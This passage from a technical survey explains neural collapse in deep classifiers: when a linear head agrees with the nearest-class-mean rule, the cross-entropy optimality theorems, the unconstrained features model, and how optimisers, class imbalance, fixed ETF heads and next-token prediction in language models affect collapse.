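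The test images that Papyan and colleagues used are a harder check of whether the head agrees with the nearest-class-mean rule. Their ImageNet networks finished with test accuracies between 50% and 64%, so the head misclassified more than a third of the test images. When the rule agrees with the head on a misclassified image, the image's embedding lies closer to another class's mean than to its own. The test embeddings have clearly not collapsed, and agreement on them depends on where the decision boundaries of the head and the rule lie.

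Some collapse does carry over to new images. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure the spread of two classes i and j relative to the distance between their means:

V = (Var_i + Var_j) / (2‖m_i − m_j‖²)

Here Var_i is the average squared distance of class i's embeddings from their mean. They prove that if V is small on the training data, it is also small for new images of the same classes, apart from error terms that typically shrink like one over the square root of the number of training images per class.

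A small V on new images makes the nearest-class-mean rule accurate. An embedding of class i can be closer to m_j only if its distance from m_i is at least half the distance between the two means. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 4·Var_i/‖m_i − m_j‖² of the class is that far away. If the two variances are equal, this fraction is 4V, so at most 4% of class i is closer to m_j when V = 0.01. The ImageNet accuracies suggest that the error terms are not small there.

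### Collapse in more recent measurements

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show strong collapse on small, easy datasets and partial collapse elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues divided the typical distance between an embedding and its class mean by the length of that mean. The ratio was 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and about 0.33 on ImageNet. On ImageNet the weight vectors were roughly equal in length, but the angles between them were unequal, and classes that networks recognise easily were further apart. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to task difficulty and partly to current training practice. Practitioners often stop training early, which cuts off the terminal phase, and data augmentation adds variation within each class.

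A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, can come close to collapse on an easy task. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small vision transformer reached an NC1 measure of 0.015 to 0.021 on MNIST and did not get below 0.01 in 800 epochs. For a simplex ETF with ten classes, an NC1 of 0.015 to 0.021 means a typical embedding is about 13% to 15% of L from its class mean. The training loss switched from cross-entropy to squared error partway through, so the result does not reflect cross-entropy alone.

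*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) reports that collapse measures improved with depth in networks of 2 to 34 layers, trained for 5,000 epochs with cross-entropy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews. Few practical training runs last that long.

The result can also depend on which embedding a study measures. Some networks have a small module, called a projector, between the main network (the encoder) and the head. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), which used 100 ImageNet classes, found much more collapse in the projector's output than in the encoder's.

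The broadest comparison, in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), tested optimisers across more than 3,900 training runs, mostly of small convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam moved the networks towards collapse, but AdamW did so only in part. AdamW shrinks the weights directly, whereas Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it. For each optimiser, the table shows the run with the lowest NC3 measure among those with over 99% training accuracy. The second column gives the length of the sum of the weight vectors, which is zero if the weights are proportional to the centred means.

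| Optimiser | Sum of weight vectors | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.000015 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

AdamW matched or beat the other two on NC1 and NC2, but its weights were much less well aligned with the class means. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. They also found that a ResNet-50 trained with AdamW on ImageNet for 90 epochs did not fully collapse. AdamW's form of weight decay is the default in many modern optimisers, so partial collapse may be common in current models.

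Part of AdamW's high NC3 value may come from a component of the weights that does not affect predictions. Adding the same vector u to every weight vector does not change the probabilities, but it changes the average weight vector and therefore the NC3 measure. The implicit centres can still be the class means, because the shift v = m_G − u/α cancels the added vector. Subtracting the average weight vector before comparing weights with means would remove this effect. The published measure does not do this, and it is unclear how much of the 0.49 would remain.

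### Does NC4 come first?

Zhao and colleagues observed that NC4 held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other three properties had emerged, and that it was largely uncorrelated with them. They dropped it from their main results as redundant. Their NC4 formula omits the biases, so it describes the head's decisions only if the biases are absent or equal. In Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's networks, too, NC4 nearly held on the training data although NC2 had not fully emerged. When the head and the nearest-class-mean rule disagreed on less than 0.1% of training data, the NC2 measure was still between 0.19 and 0.27, down from between 0.70 and 1.27 at the start.

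NC4 can appear early because it depends only on the classifiers' decisions. Two classifiers with different boundaries disagree only on embeddings that lie between those boundaries. In the two-class example with the wrong biases, this is the strip where 2x + y is between 6 and 8. A network that separates its classes well places few embeddings there, so the disagreement can be close to zero while the weights are still poorly aligned with the means.

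Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the implicit centres lie at the class means, and so is a low NC1 value. Alqithami (2026) points out in *CÆNL* that a single ratio of within-class to between-class spread can't verify the angles between the means, the alignment of the head or agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule. A more direct test would fit α and check how much b_c + (α/2)‖m_c‖² varies across classes, since these offsets must be equal.

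## Why minimising cross-entropy turns class means into centres

The distance identity holds for every head, so it cannot explain why a head's implicit centres move to the class means. The loss and whatever limits the size of the weights and embeddings must cause this.

### A low loss is not enough

Beggas gives an example with three classes and one training example per class, whose logits are

- class 1: t·(2, 0, −2)
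- class 2: t·(−2, 2, 0)
- class 3: t·(−2, 0, 2)

In every row, the correct logit exceeds the other two by 2t and 4t, so the loss on each example is log(1 + exp(−2t) + exp(−4t)), which tends to zero as t grows. Under neural collapse, any two rows would have a cosine of −1/2, but here, for every t, the cosines are −1/2 for classes 1 and 2, −1 for classes 1 and 3, and +1/2 for classes 2 and 3. A network could therefore bring its loss towards zero along this path without approaching a simplex ETF.

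But each row of this arrangement has length 2.83t, and three rows of that length at 120 degrees to each other have a lower loss. At t = 1 the loss is 0.061 instead of 0.143, and at t = 5 it is 0.00000006 instead of 0.000045. Cross-entropy favours the symmetric arrangement only when the logits being compared have the same length.

### The best logits of a given length

Beggas's theorem on logits of fixed length ρ, which also gave the best case for the maximum over competitors, rests on two inequalities. Shifting the logits to sum to zero changes no probabilities and makes the competing logits average −ℓ_y/(C − 1).

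Jensen's inequality states that the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, with equality only when all the numbers are equal. Applied to the C − 1 competing terms in the loss, it gives

Σ_{c≠y} exp(ℓ_c − ℓ_y) ≥ (C − 1) exp(−ℓ_y·C/(C − 1))

So for a given correct logit, the loss is lowest when the competing logits are all equal.

The right-hand side falls as ℓ_y rises, so the next step is to find the largest possible ℓ_y. Let u_y be the one-hot label minus its average, a vector with 1 − 1/C in position y and −1/C everywhere else. Because the logits sum to zero, ℓ_y equals the dot product ℓ·u_y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and reaches it only when the vectors point the same way. The length of u_y is √((C − 1)/C), so

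ℓ_y ≤ ρ√((C − 1)/C)

Substituting this into the previous bound gives the lowest loss at length ρ:

log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−ρ√(C/(C − 1))))

Only the vector of length ρ in the direction of u_y attains this bound. Its competing logits are equal, so both inequalities hold with equality.

Each class c has its own best direction, u_c. Each of these directions has squared length (C − 1)/C, and any two have dot product −1/C, so the cosine between them is −1/(C − 1) and together they form a simplex ETF. The class means could still have different lengths. Beggas limits their total squared length and proves that an equal split is the unique optimum, because each extra unit of squared length lowers a class's loss by less than the one before. With three classes, squared lengths of 4, 4 and 4 give a total loss of 0.48, while 1, 4 and 7 give 0.70.

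### From logits to embeddings and weights

The theorem concerns logits, and many arrangements of embeddings and weights produce the same logits. For example, suppose three embeddings lie at 120 degrees to each other, at (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), and the weight vectors equal them. Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding and halving the first coordinate of every weight vector leaves all the logits unchanged, but it changes the cosine between the second and third embeddings from −0.5 to −0.85, and the cosine between their weight vectors from −0.5 to +0.14.

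A limit on total size removes this freedom. For one embedding z_c and one weight vector w_c per class,

½ Σ_c (‖z_c‖² + ‖w_c‖²) = Σ_c z_c·w_c + ½ Σ_c ‖z_c − w_c‖²

The first sum on the right adds up the correct logits, so for fixed logits it is constant and the left-hand side is smallest when z_c = w_c for every class. In the example, the left-hand side is 3 before the stretching and 4.7 after it. When z_c = w_c, the logits are the dot products between embeddings, so the embeddings and the weights both form the simplex ETF given by the logits.

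### The unconstrained features model

The unconstrained features model combines these steps in a single problem. It drops all the layers before the head and treats each training embedding as a free variable, optimised together with the head's weights. The justification is that large networks can produce almost any set of embeddings for their training data. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence for this in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*. They trained large networks on random labels, so that the images in a class had nothing in common, and collapse still appeared.

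The simplest theorem is by Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*. They take one embedding per class and no biases, and require every embedding and weight vector to have length 1. If d ≥ C − 1, the loss is lowest exactly when z_c = w_c for every class and these vectors form a simplex ETF. Their proof applies Jensen's inequality across the competing classes, as above, and then again across the training examples. This reduces the problem to maximising

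Σ_c (w_c − w̄)·(z_c − z̄)

where w̄ and z̄ are the averages of the weight vectors and the embeddings. The sum can't exceed C, since all the vectors have length 1, and it equals C only when both averages are zero and w_c = z_c.

Lu and Steinerberger have to fix the length of the weights, because longer weights would otherwise always lower the loss. If each weight vector may have any length up to α, the optimum has w_c = αz_c and the angles stay the same. With α = 1 and ten classes, the optimal loss is 1.38, and the correct class has a probability of only 0.25. So the symmetric geometry can be optimal even when the loss is high, and a low loss does not guarantee that geometry.

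No simplex ETF fits in d dimensions if there are more than d + 1 classes. For a version of the problem with weights tied to the embeddings, Lu and Steinerberger prove that the best embeddings spread uniformly over the sphere as the number of classes grows with d fixed.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues replace the fixed lengths with penalties, which is closer to ordinary weight decay. With n examples in each class, they minimise

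average loss + (λ_W/2) Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + (λ_Z/2) Σ_i ‖z_i‖² + (λ_b/2) Σ_c b_c²

They prove that if d ≥ C, every global minimum has equal biases, weight vectors that form a simplex ETF, and

z_i = √(λ_W/(nλ_Z)) · w_y

for every example i of class y. They call the condition d ≥ C necessary, but a simplex ETF needs only C − 1 dimensions, as three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane show.

This problem is not convex, but Zhu, Ding and colleagues prove that when d > C it has no poor local minima where training could get stuck. Every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, from which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, although the theorem doesn't limit how long it can stay near one.

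They also trained a ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and LBFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss. Collapse appeared with all three, and they take this as evidence that the loss and the network's capacity matter more than the optimiser. The AdamW measurements by Zhao and colleagues limit that conclusion.

In a network that ends with a ReLU, the embeddings can't average to zero as the theorem requires. Zhu, Ding and colleagues reply that the biases can compensate. If you add a vector s to every embedding and subtract w_c·s from each bias, the logits don't change, and the adjusted biases meet the condition for the nearest-class-mean rule. This leaves the cross-entropy term unchanged, but shifting the embeddings away from a zero average increases the penalty on their length, so the optimum under a ReLU can have a different shape.

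### Why the weights follow the means

The link between weights and means comes from the head's gradient, and it doesn't need free embeddings. Suppose that training minimises the average loss over N examples plus (λ/2) Σ_c ‖w_c‖². At a stationary point, the gradient with respect to each weight vector is zero, so

λw_c = (1/N) Σ_i (t_ic − p_ic) z_i

Here t_ic is 1 if example i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise, and p_ic is the probability that the model gives class c on that example. So each weight vector is a sum of embeddings, weighted by the model's error on each example. A class mean weights all examples of the class equally. The weight vector and the class mean therefore generally point in different directions, and they differ most when a few hard examples produce most of the error.

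The difference disappears under collapse. Assume that every embedding lies at its class mean, that the classes are balanced, and that each wrong class has the same probability q on every example. The examples of class c then contribute with weight (C − 1)q, and those of every other class with weight −q:

λw_c = (1/C) [(C − 1)q·m_c − q Σ_{k≠c} m_k] = q(m_c − m_G)

which gives

w_c = (q/λ)(m_c − m_G)

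This is the alignment in NC3, with q/λ as the common scale.

The same assumptions determine the distances between the means. Let G be the log of the ratio between the correct class's probability and q. At m_c, the logit of class c exceeds that of class k by G, and at m_k the logit of class k exceeds that of class c by G. Adding the two equations gives

(q/λ) ‖m_c − m_k‖² = 2G

All pairs of class means are therefore equally far apart, so after centring they form a simplex ETF. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that b_c + (q/2λ)‖m_c‖² is the same for every class. These quantities are the offsets for β = q/λ and v = m_G, so with this choice the implicit centres are exactly the class means.

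For example, the head in the last section, with means (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) and a scale of 1.5, has logits of 4, −2 and −2 at the first mean, which gives q = 0.0025. The head is stationary if λ = q/1.5, or about 0.0016. Stronger weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises q until the head settles at a smaller scale.

Singh and colleagues claimed that a head's centres become the class centroids over time. The derivation makes this claim precise and identifies the conditions it needs: collapsed embeddings, balanced classes, equal wrong-class probabilities and weight decay. It also suggests a time scale. Zhao and colleagues note that the gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the weight vectors sum to zero across the classes, so only weight decay changes the sum of the weight vectors. Under continuous gradient descent, that sum shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt). With λ =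 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.05, it takes 40,000 steps without momentum to shrink by a factor of e.

The derivation assumes that the embeddings have collapsed. In the unconstrained features model, the penalty on their length ensures this. With the penalty, the loss on each embedding has exactly one minimum for a given head, and that minimum is the same for all embeddings of a class. They therefore coincide at any stationary point, whether or not the classes are balanced. Combining this with the condition on the weights gives q = √(nλ_Wλ_Z) in the problem that Zhu, Ding and colleagues studied. This value must be below 1/C. If the penalties are too strong for that, every weight and embedding is zero at the minimum.

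### Training without weight decay

Without penalties on their size, the embeddings and weights grow without bound, so only their direction can converge. For the unconstrained features model, Ji and colleagues proved that under continuous gradient descent this direction approaches a stationary point of a maximum-margin problem, which chooses both the embeddings and the weights to minimise their total squared length. The problem's global minima show neural collapse, and its other stationary points are saddles. The proof did not settle whether training could end at a saddle.

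*Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gave the first proof that cross-entropy training with more than two classes and no penalty reaches neural collapse, though only from a special family of starting points. The proof requires balanced classes, a number of classes that is a power of two, and initial weights and embeddings built from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to each other. From such a start, the logits are always a combination of C − 1 fixed patterns, and training changes only the strength of each pattern. Neural collapse is the case in which all the strengths are equal. If every strength is positive at the start, their ratios approach 1 during training, and a measure of their inequality, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, falls throughout.

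Training can take an indirect path to equal strengths. The ordinary Euclidean distance from equal strengths falls steadily for two or four classes, but it can rise for eight or more. In one simulation with eight classes, four strengths started at 1 and three at 0.001. The distance dipped briefly, then rose for the rest of the run as the network moved towards a saddle at which the weak patterns are absent. The gradients shrink exponentially as the logits grow, so training can remain near such a saddle for an arbitrarily long time, which an analysis of the limit alone would not show.

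Garrod and colleagues also explain why researchers rarely observe such detours. When the weights and embeddings start from very small random values and d is large, the logits approximate a simplex ETF before they have grown much. In simulations with four classes, both the random and the Hadamard starts reached collapse.

### How close a near-optimal loss must come

These theorems describe minima and limits, but real training stops earlier. Pan (2023), in *Mathematical Guarantees of Near-Optimal Cross-Entropy Loss Through Neural Collapse*, a master's thesis, asks how far from collapse a network can be when its loss is close to the minimum. Let A be a bound on the root-mean-square length of the embeddings and B a bound on that of the weight vectors. With balanced classes and no biases, the lowest possible average loss is

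m = log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−AB·C/(C − 1)))

This is the fixed-length formula with ρ = AB√(C/(C − 1)).

Pan proves that if the average loss is at most m + ε for a small ε, then two bounds hold for any small fraction δ of exceptions:

- In all but a fraction δ of classes, the average cosine between embeddings of the class is at least 1 minus an error of order √(ε/δ).
- For all but a fraction δ of pairs of classes, the average cosine between their embeddings is at most −1/(C − 1) plus an error of order (ε/δ)^(1/6).

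Choosing δ below 1/C makes the first bound cover every class. Both errors also contain a factor that grows roughly exponentially with AB.

The sixth root makes the second bound weak, since halving its error requires an ε 64 times smaller. Because of the exponential factor, the loss must be near m, not merely near zero. In Beggas's example at t = 5, the loss is only 0.000045, but that is about 750 times the minimum for logits of that length. Pan gives no explicit constants, so we can't insert a network's measured loss and calculate a cosine.

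The theorem covers any network that reaches such a loss, regardless of how its earlier layers work or how it was trained. Stronger weight decay reduces A and B and so tightens the bounds. Pan assumes that a batch normalisation layer, which rescales each coordinate of the embeddings to a trainable size, comes just before the head. The root-mean-square embedding length then equals the length of the vector of trainable sizes, so weight decay on that vector directly limits the embeddings. In Pan's experiments, collapse was strongest in networks with both batch normalisation and weight decay.

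The bounds apply to angles but not lengths, so they don't guarantee that the implicit centres lie at the class means, which also requires the centred means to have equal length.

### Networks instead of free embeddings

Critics of the unconstrained features model point out that a network can't move its embeddings independently of one another, so the model's gradients differ from those in real training. Weight decay on a network's parameters also differs from a penalty on the length of its embeddings. Two results from 2025 address these objections for particular kinds of network.

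Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, study a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, trained on cross-entropy without weight decay. Their theorem requires that dot products be positive between inputs of the same class and negative between inputs of different classes. It also requires training to start from very small, balanced weights, along with further conditions on the data and the initial weights. Few real datasets meet the dot-product condition exactly, but Min, Zhu and Vidal report that simple real data meet it approximately and behave as the theorem predicts.

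In the limit, the embeddings of each class lie along a single ray from the origin. The rays of different classes are at right angles, because a ReLU doesn't allow negative coordinates, and the weight vectors align with the class directions after centring. Min and colleagues trace this to two phases, which they describe in detail for two classes. While the weights are still small, the hidden units turn towards the data of one class or the other, which makes the embeddings of different classes orthogonal. Later, the drift towards a maximum margin compresses each class onto its ray.

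Confining each class's embeddings to a ray is a weaker condition than confining them to a point, and the nearest-class-mean rule can fail under it. Suppose the rays of classes 1 and 2 are perpendicular, and their means lie 4 units and 1 unit along them. A class-1 embedding of length 1.8 has squared distance 4.84 from its own mean and 4.24 from the mean of class 2, so the rule misclassifies it. Min and colleagues note that a layer that scales all embeddings to the same length would reduce each ray to a point.

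*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* proves the second result, for ResNets and transformers with weight decay on most parameters and layer normalisation, which gives every embedding the same length. As the number of blocks grows, the global optima of the whole network approach those of an unconstrained features model with embeddings of fixed length. With cross-entropy and balanced classes, that model's optima are fully collapsed. The paper's experiments also found stronger collapse in deeper networks.

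A rough calculation suggests why depth matters. Each block adds a small change to its input, so a network with L blocks can divide a large change into L pieces. If each block has one weight matrix, each matrix can have a size of about 1/L. The squares of these sizes then add up to about 1/L, which tends to zero as L grows. Moving the embeddings to their best positions therefore adds almost nothing to the weight decay penalty, as if the embeddings were free variables. If each block has two weight matrices in sequence, their product must have a size of about 1/L, so each matrix has a size of about 1/√L and the total penalty doesn't shrink. This fits the conditions of the theorem, which for blocks with two matrices also requires the strength of the weight decay to tend to zero.

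The theorem describes the best possible parameters but doesn't prove that training finds them. For transformers, each position in a text is an example and the next token is its class. The conclusion about collapse requires identical contexts to have identical labels, but in ordinary text the same words can have several continuations. It also requires classes to be equally frequent, but some tokens are much more common than others. So the result supports the free-embedding model more directly for deep image classifiers than for language models.

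### Collapse under other losses

Losses without a softmax also produce neural collapse, so collapse does not depend on the distance form of softmax. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, trained three families of network on five image datasets with squared error and found all four properties. They split the loss into three parts, which depend on the spread within classes, the arrangement of the means and weights, and how far the head is from the best head for the current embeddings. The last part became negligible early in training. The arrangement part fell fastest, so the class means spread out before the embeddings contracted around them.

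Binary cross-entropy treats a problem with C classes as C separate yes-or-no questions, each with its own probability computed from a single logit. Adding the same number to every logit changes this loss, so the term ½‖z‖² − v·z, which cancels in the softmax, doesn't cancel here, and the loss is no longer a function of differences between squared distances. Even so, Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, prove that in the unconstrained features model with balanced classes, the global minima of binary cross-entropy have the same collapsed geometry as those of cross-entropy and differ only in the biases. When the biases are unpenalised, cross-entropy is minimised by any common value, whereas binary cross-entropy has a single best one. When they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the collapse measures fell faster in the first 20 epochs with binary cross-entropy than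 with cross-entropy.

Label smoothing, which gives each wrong class a small target probability, is weaker evidence because it keeps the softmax. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, trained ResNets for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. With 5% smoothing, collapse came sooner, and NC1 and NC2 reached lower values than with one-hot labels. They attribute the difference to the smoothed loss reaching its minimum only if the wrong classes all have equal probabilities, whereas plain cross-entropy doesn't constrain how the wrong logits vary. Their claim about cross-entropy is true only when the logits can grow freely. At a fixed length, cross-entropy also requires equal wrong logits, by the Jensen step above. Smoothing imposes this requirement without a length limit, because soft labels give the loss a minimum at finite logits.

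In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) help separate the causes by varying the label vectors under squared error. They prove that in the unconstrained features model with balanced classes, the embeddings of each class coincide for any choice of label vectors. This is because replacing the embeddings of a class with their average never raises a convex loss, and it lowers the length penalty unless they were already equal. The same argument applies to cross-entropy.

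The alignment of weights and means (NC3) is less robust. If Massion and colleagues rotate all the label vectors together, the optimal weights rotate with them but the embeddings do not, so NC3 fails. The weights and means then match only up to a rotation or reflection. One-hot labels make the two line up directly.

With one-hot labels and a weak penalty on the biases, the uncentred class means form a simplex ETF. As the penalty grows, they move towards being orthogonal. The centred means form a simplex ETF in both cases, so the difference is only a shift of all the means together.

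According to these results, the cause lies in properties that the losses share. Each loss is convex in the logits, treats the classes symmetrically, and acts on products of weights and embeddings whose total length is limited or penalised. Softmax cross-entropy is one such loss. For all of these losses, the distance identity still explains the final step to the nearest-class-mean rule, because that step depends only on which logit is largest. Softmax is the only one for which the distances to the class means also give the model's probabilities.

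## When the classifier and the nearest class mean disagree

The theorems on neural collapse assume classes of equal size, at least C − 1 embedding dimensions, one correct label per input, and a limit on the lengths of weights and embeddings. Many real classifiers don't meet all of these conditions. Their heads still divide the embedding space into a power diagram, but their decisions can differ from those of the nearest-class-mean rule.

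### Unequal class sizes

Suppose each embedding is a single number and two classes have their means at −1 and +1. The logits are 2·m_c·z + b_c, so the weights align with the means. The bias of the class at +1 exceeds the other by log 9 (about 2.2). In the Gaussian reading of softmax, this is the correct difference if the class at +1 is nine times as common as the other.

The two logits are equal where 4z + log 9 = 0, so the head's boundary is at about −0.55. The nearest-class-mean rule has its boundary at 0, so the head assigns embeddings between −0.55 and 0 to the class with the farther mean. For example, an embedding at −0.3 has squared distance 0.49 from the mean at −1 and 1.69 from the mean at +1, yet the head gives the class at +1 a probability of 0.73. The offsets alone cause this disagreement. The head is still a nearest-centre classifier, but its centres are at about −1.55 and 0.45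 rather than at the class means.

This disagreement is not a defect if the test data have the same imbalance. If each class is also Gaussian with variance ½, this head is the best possible classifier, even though it disagrees with the nearest-class-mean rule on 7.6% of embeddings.

| Classifier | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Error at 1:9 | Error at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 26.2% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 13.8% |
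| Nearest class mean | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

The head halves the total error but makes more errors on the rare class. On a test set with equal class sizes, the nearest-class-mean rule is better. At class ratios above about 55 to 1, the boundary would move past −1, and the head would assign even the rare class's mean to the common class.

### Minority collapse

The example keeps the weights and class means fixed, but in training, imbalance changes both. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang, He and colleagues studied a version of the unconstrained features model that caps the average squared length of the weights and embeddings. They divided the classes into large and small ones and computed the best arrangement for different ratios R of large to small class size. As R grows, the angles between the small classes' weight vectors shrink, and above a finite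 ratio the vectors become identical, which the paper calls minority collapse. They found the merger at a finite ratio numerically, and proved that the differences between the vectors go to zero as R goes to infinity.

The condition that links weights to embeddings under weight decay helps explain the merger. At a stationary point, λw_c = (1/N) Σ_i (t_ic − p_ic) z_i. Take two rare classes a and b with n examples each, and suppose that the model gives them equal probabilities on every example of the other classes. Subtracting one condition from the other cancels all those examples and leaves

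λ(w_a − w_b) = (1/N) [Σ_{i in a} (1 − p_ia + p_ib) z_i − Σ_{i in b} (1 − p_ib + p_ia) z_i]

Only 2n terms remain, and no coefficient exceeds 2. If no embedding is longer than r, the distance between the two weight vectors is at most 4nr/(λN). This distance therefore goes to zero as n/N, each rare class's share of the training set, goes to zero. Yang and colleagues describe the same process in terms of the gradient. The few examples of a rare class pull its weight vector towards them, while the many examples of other classes push all the rare vectors in nearly the same direction.

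When two classes have the same weight vector, an embedding has the same loss under either label. In the unconstrained features model, the two classes then have the same optimal embeddings, so their means are also the same. Neither the linear classifier nor the nearest-class-mean rule can separate them. Imbalance can therefore cause both classifiers to fail while agreeing with each other.

Fang and colleagues tested the prediction with VGG and ResNet networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, keeping three, five or seven of the ten classes at full size and shrinking the rest. The weight vectors of the small classes became parallel when R was large enough, and stronger weight decay lowered the ratio at which this happened, as the bound above suggests. For a ResNet18 with seven large classes, the vectors merged completely only at a ratio of 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves two images in each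 small class, and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which leaves one.

Test accuracy on the small classes falls earlier. Fang and colleagues kept six FashionMNIST images in each small class and raised the large classes from six images to 6,000. Accuracy on the small classes fell, even though the network had as many images of them as before. With 6,000 images in each large class, it was 15% to 20% for a VGG11 and 6% to 34% for a ResNet18, depending on the number of large classes. Repeating the small classes' images during training raised these ranges to 31% to 57% and 8% to 53%, respectively, at the best of four repetition rates. The best rate was never 1,000, which restores balance in the loss, perhaps because repetition adds no new images.

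### A head fixed in advance

Yang and colleagues kept the weight vectors of rare classes from merging by fixing the head as a simplex ETF with a random orientation and training only the layers before it. If each embedding is treated as a free variable with a capped length, its loss then does not depend on any other embedding. Its best position is therefore the same whether its class has five examples or 5,000, and by symmetry it lies along its class's weight vector. At this optimum the class means are equally long and proportional to the weights, and the head has no biases, so it agrees exactly with the nearest-class-mean rule.

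In a network, all the embeddings share parameters, and the large classes still dominate the updates. The table shows test accuracy for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The ratio is between the sizes of the largest and smallest classes.

| Head and loss | 200:1 | 100:1 | 50:1 | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head, cross-entropy | 66.1% | 71.0% | 77.1% | 93.4% |
| Fixed ETF, cross-entropy | 60.4% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 92.6% |
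| Fixed ETF, squared loss | 68.4% | 73.0% | 78.4% | 92.9% |

The fixed head helped at moderate imbalance, but at 200:1 it needed the squared loss, which pulls features toward their own class's vector without pushing them away from the others. On an imbalanced version of ImageNet, the fixed head with the squared loss scored 41.8% after 90 epochs, against 34.6% for ordinary training. After 180 epochs the scores were 44.7% and 44.3%, so the method mainly made training faster.

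Later comparisons are less favourable to the fixed head. Koromilas and colleagues (*Neural Collapse by Design*) found that with the squared loss it was about one point worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 at ratios of 10:1, 50:1 and 100:1, but about one point better on CIFAR-10 at the two higher ratios. Fan, Li and colleagues (*BCE3S*, 2025) argue that a head chosen before training struggles to align with the embeddings the network learns. They instead train the weight vectors and add a loss term that pushes every pair of them apart, so that rare classes are repelled as strongly as common ones.

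### More classes than the embedding can separate equally

When the number of classes C exceeds d + 1, a simplex ETF does not fit in d dimensions, so the classes must be arranged differently. Jiang and colleagues describe this arrangement for unit-length embeddings and weight vectors at a temperature close to zero, where minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising the smallest margin.

The one-vs-rest distance for class c is the distance from w_c to the convex hull of the other weight vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A softmax code is an arrangement of the weight vectors that makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. For four classes on the unit circle, the corners of a square give every class a distance of 1, while a rectangle whose short sides span 60 degrees gives 0.87. If d is at least C − 1, the softmax code is the simplex ETF.

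When the weights are fixed, this distance is the largest value that the smallest margin of a class-c embedding can take. The embedding reaches that value by pointing in the direction from the nearest point of the hull to w_c. In the square, the nearest point is the origin, so the best embedding lies on w_c. In the rectangle, the best embedding is 30 degrees away from w_c. The best embeddings therefore do not always align with the weights, and Jiang and colleagues prove alignment only under technical conditions on the softmax code.

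Where those conditions hold, the classifier still picks the class with the nearest mean. The weights and class means are the same unit vectors, so every class has the same offset and the class with the nearest mean always has the largest logit, whatever the angles between the means. However, the means are no longer equally separated. Jiang and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cat and dog, tend to get weight vectors that are close together, and that forcing a different assignment produced worse models.

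This argument depends on the unit lengths. Jiang and colleagues report that networks trained with weight decay instead do not produce equally long embeddings when there are many classes. Unequal lengths generally lead to unequal offsets, and the head's cells then form a power diagram around the class means instead of a nearest-mean partition.

### Language models

Next-token prediction violates nearly all the conditions. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained transformers on TinyStories, 2.1 million short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each of the 29,233 distinct tokens is a class, so there were far more classes than embedding dimensions, which ranged from 64 to 1,024. The classes were also uneven in size, with a mean of about 16,000 occurrences per token and a standard deviation of over 32,000. They trained 30 architectures with one to 12 layers, for one,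 three or ten epochs and with two strengths of weight decay.

The labels are also ambiguous. Over half the training sequences begin "Once upon a time", and three-quarters of these continue with a comma. The embedding of such a context can't lie on the means of several tokens at once, so exact collapse is impossible however long training continues.

The classifier and the nearest-class-mean rule still agreed on held-out text far more often than chance, and agreement generally rose with model size and training. At some depths, widening the model did not change the agreement rate or lowered it, until longer training reversed the effect. Wu and Papyan plot these rates but do not tabulate them. The alignment between weight vectors and centred class means did not increase consistently with width or depth, but it varied less across tokens in wider models.

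As in the image networks, agreement depends only on which class each rule ranks first, so it can rise without better alignment. The match also requires the centred class means to have equal lengths, and these lengths did become more uniform as models grew.

The lengths of the centred class means were still far from equal in the widest and deepest model after ten epochs. In scaled units, the centred mean of "wave" had a length of 43.5 and that of "well" 55.3, against an average of 106.9. Wu and Papyan attribute the short means of such words to their several meanings. An embedding at the global mean is closest to the class with the shortest centred mean, so the nearest-class-mean rule favours such words for embeddings near the global mean, whatever the head predicts.

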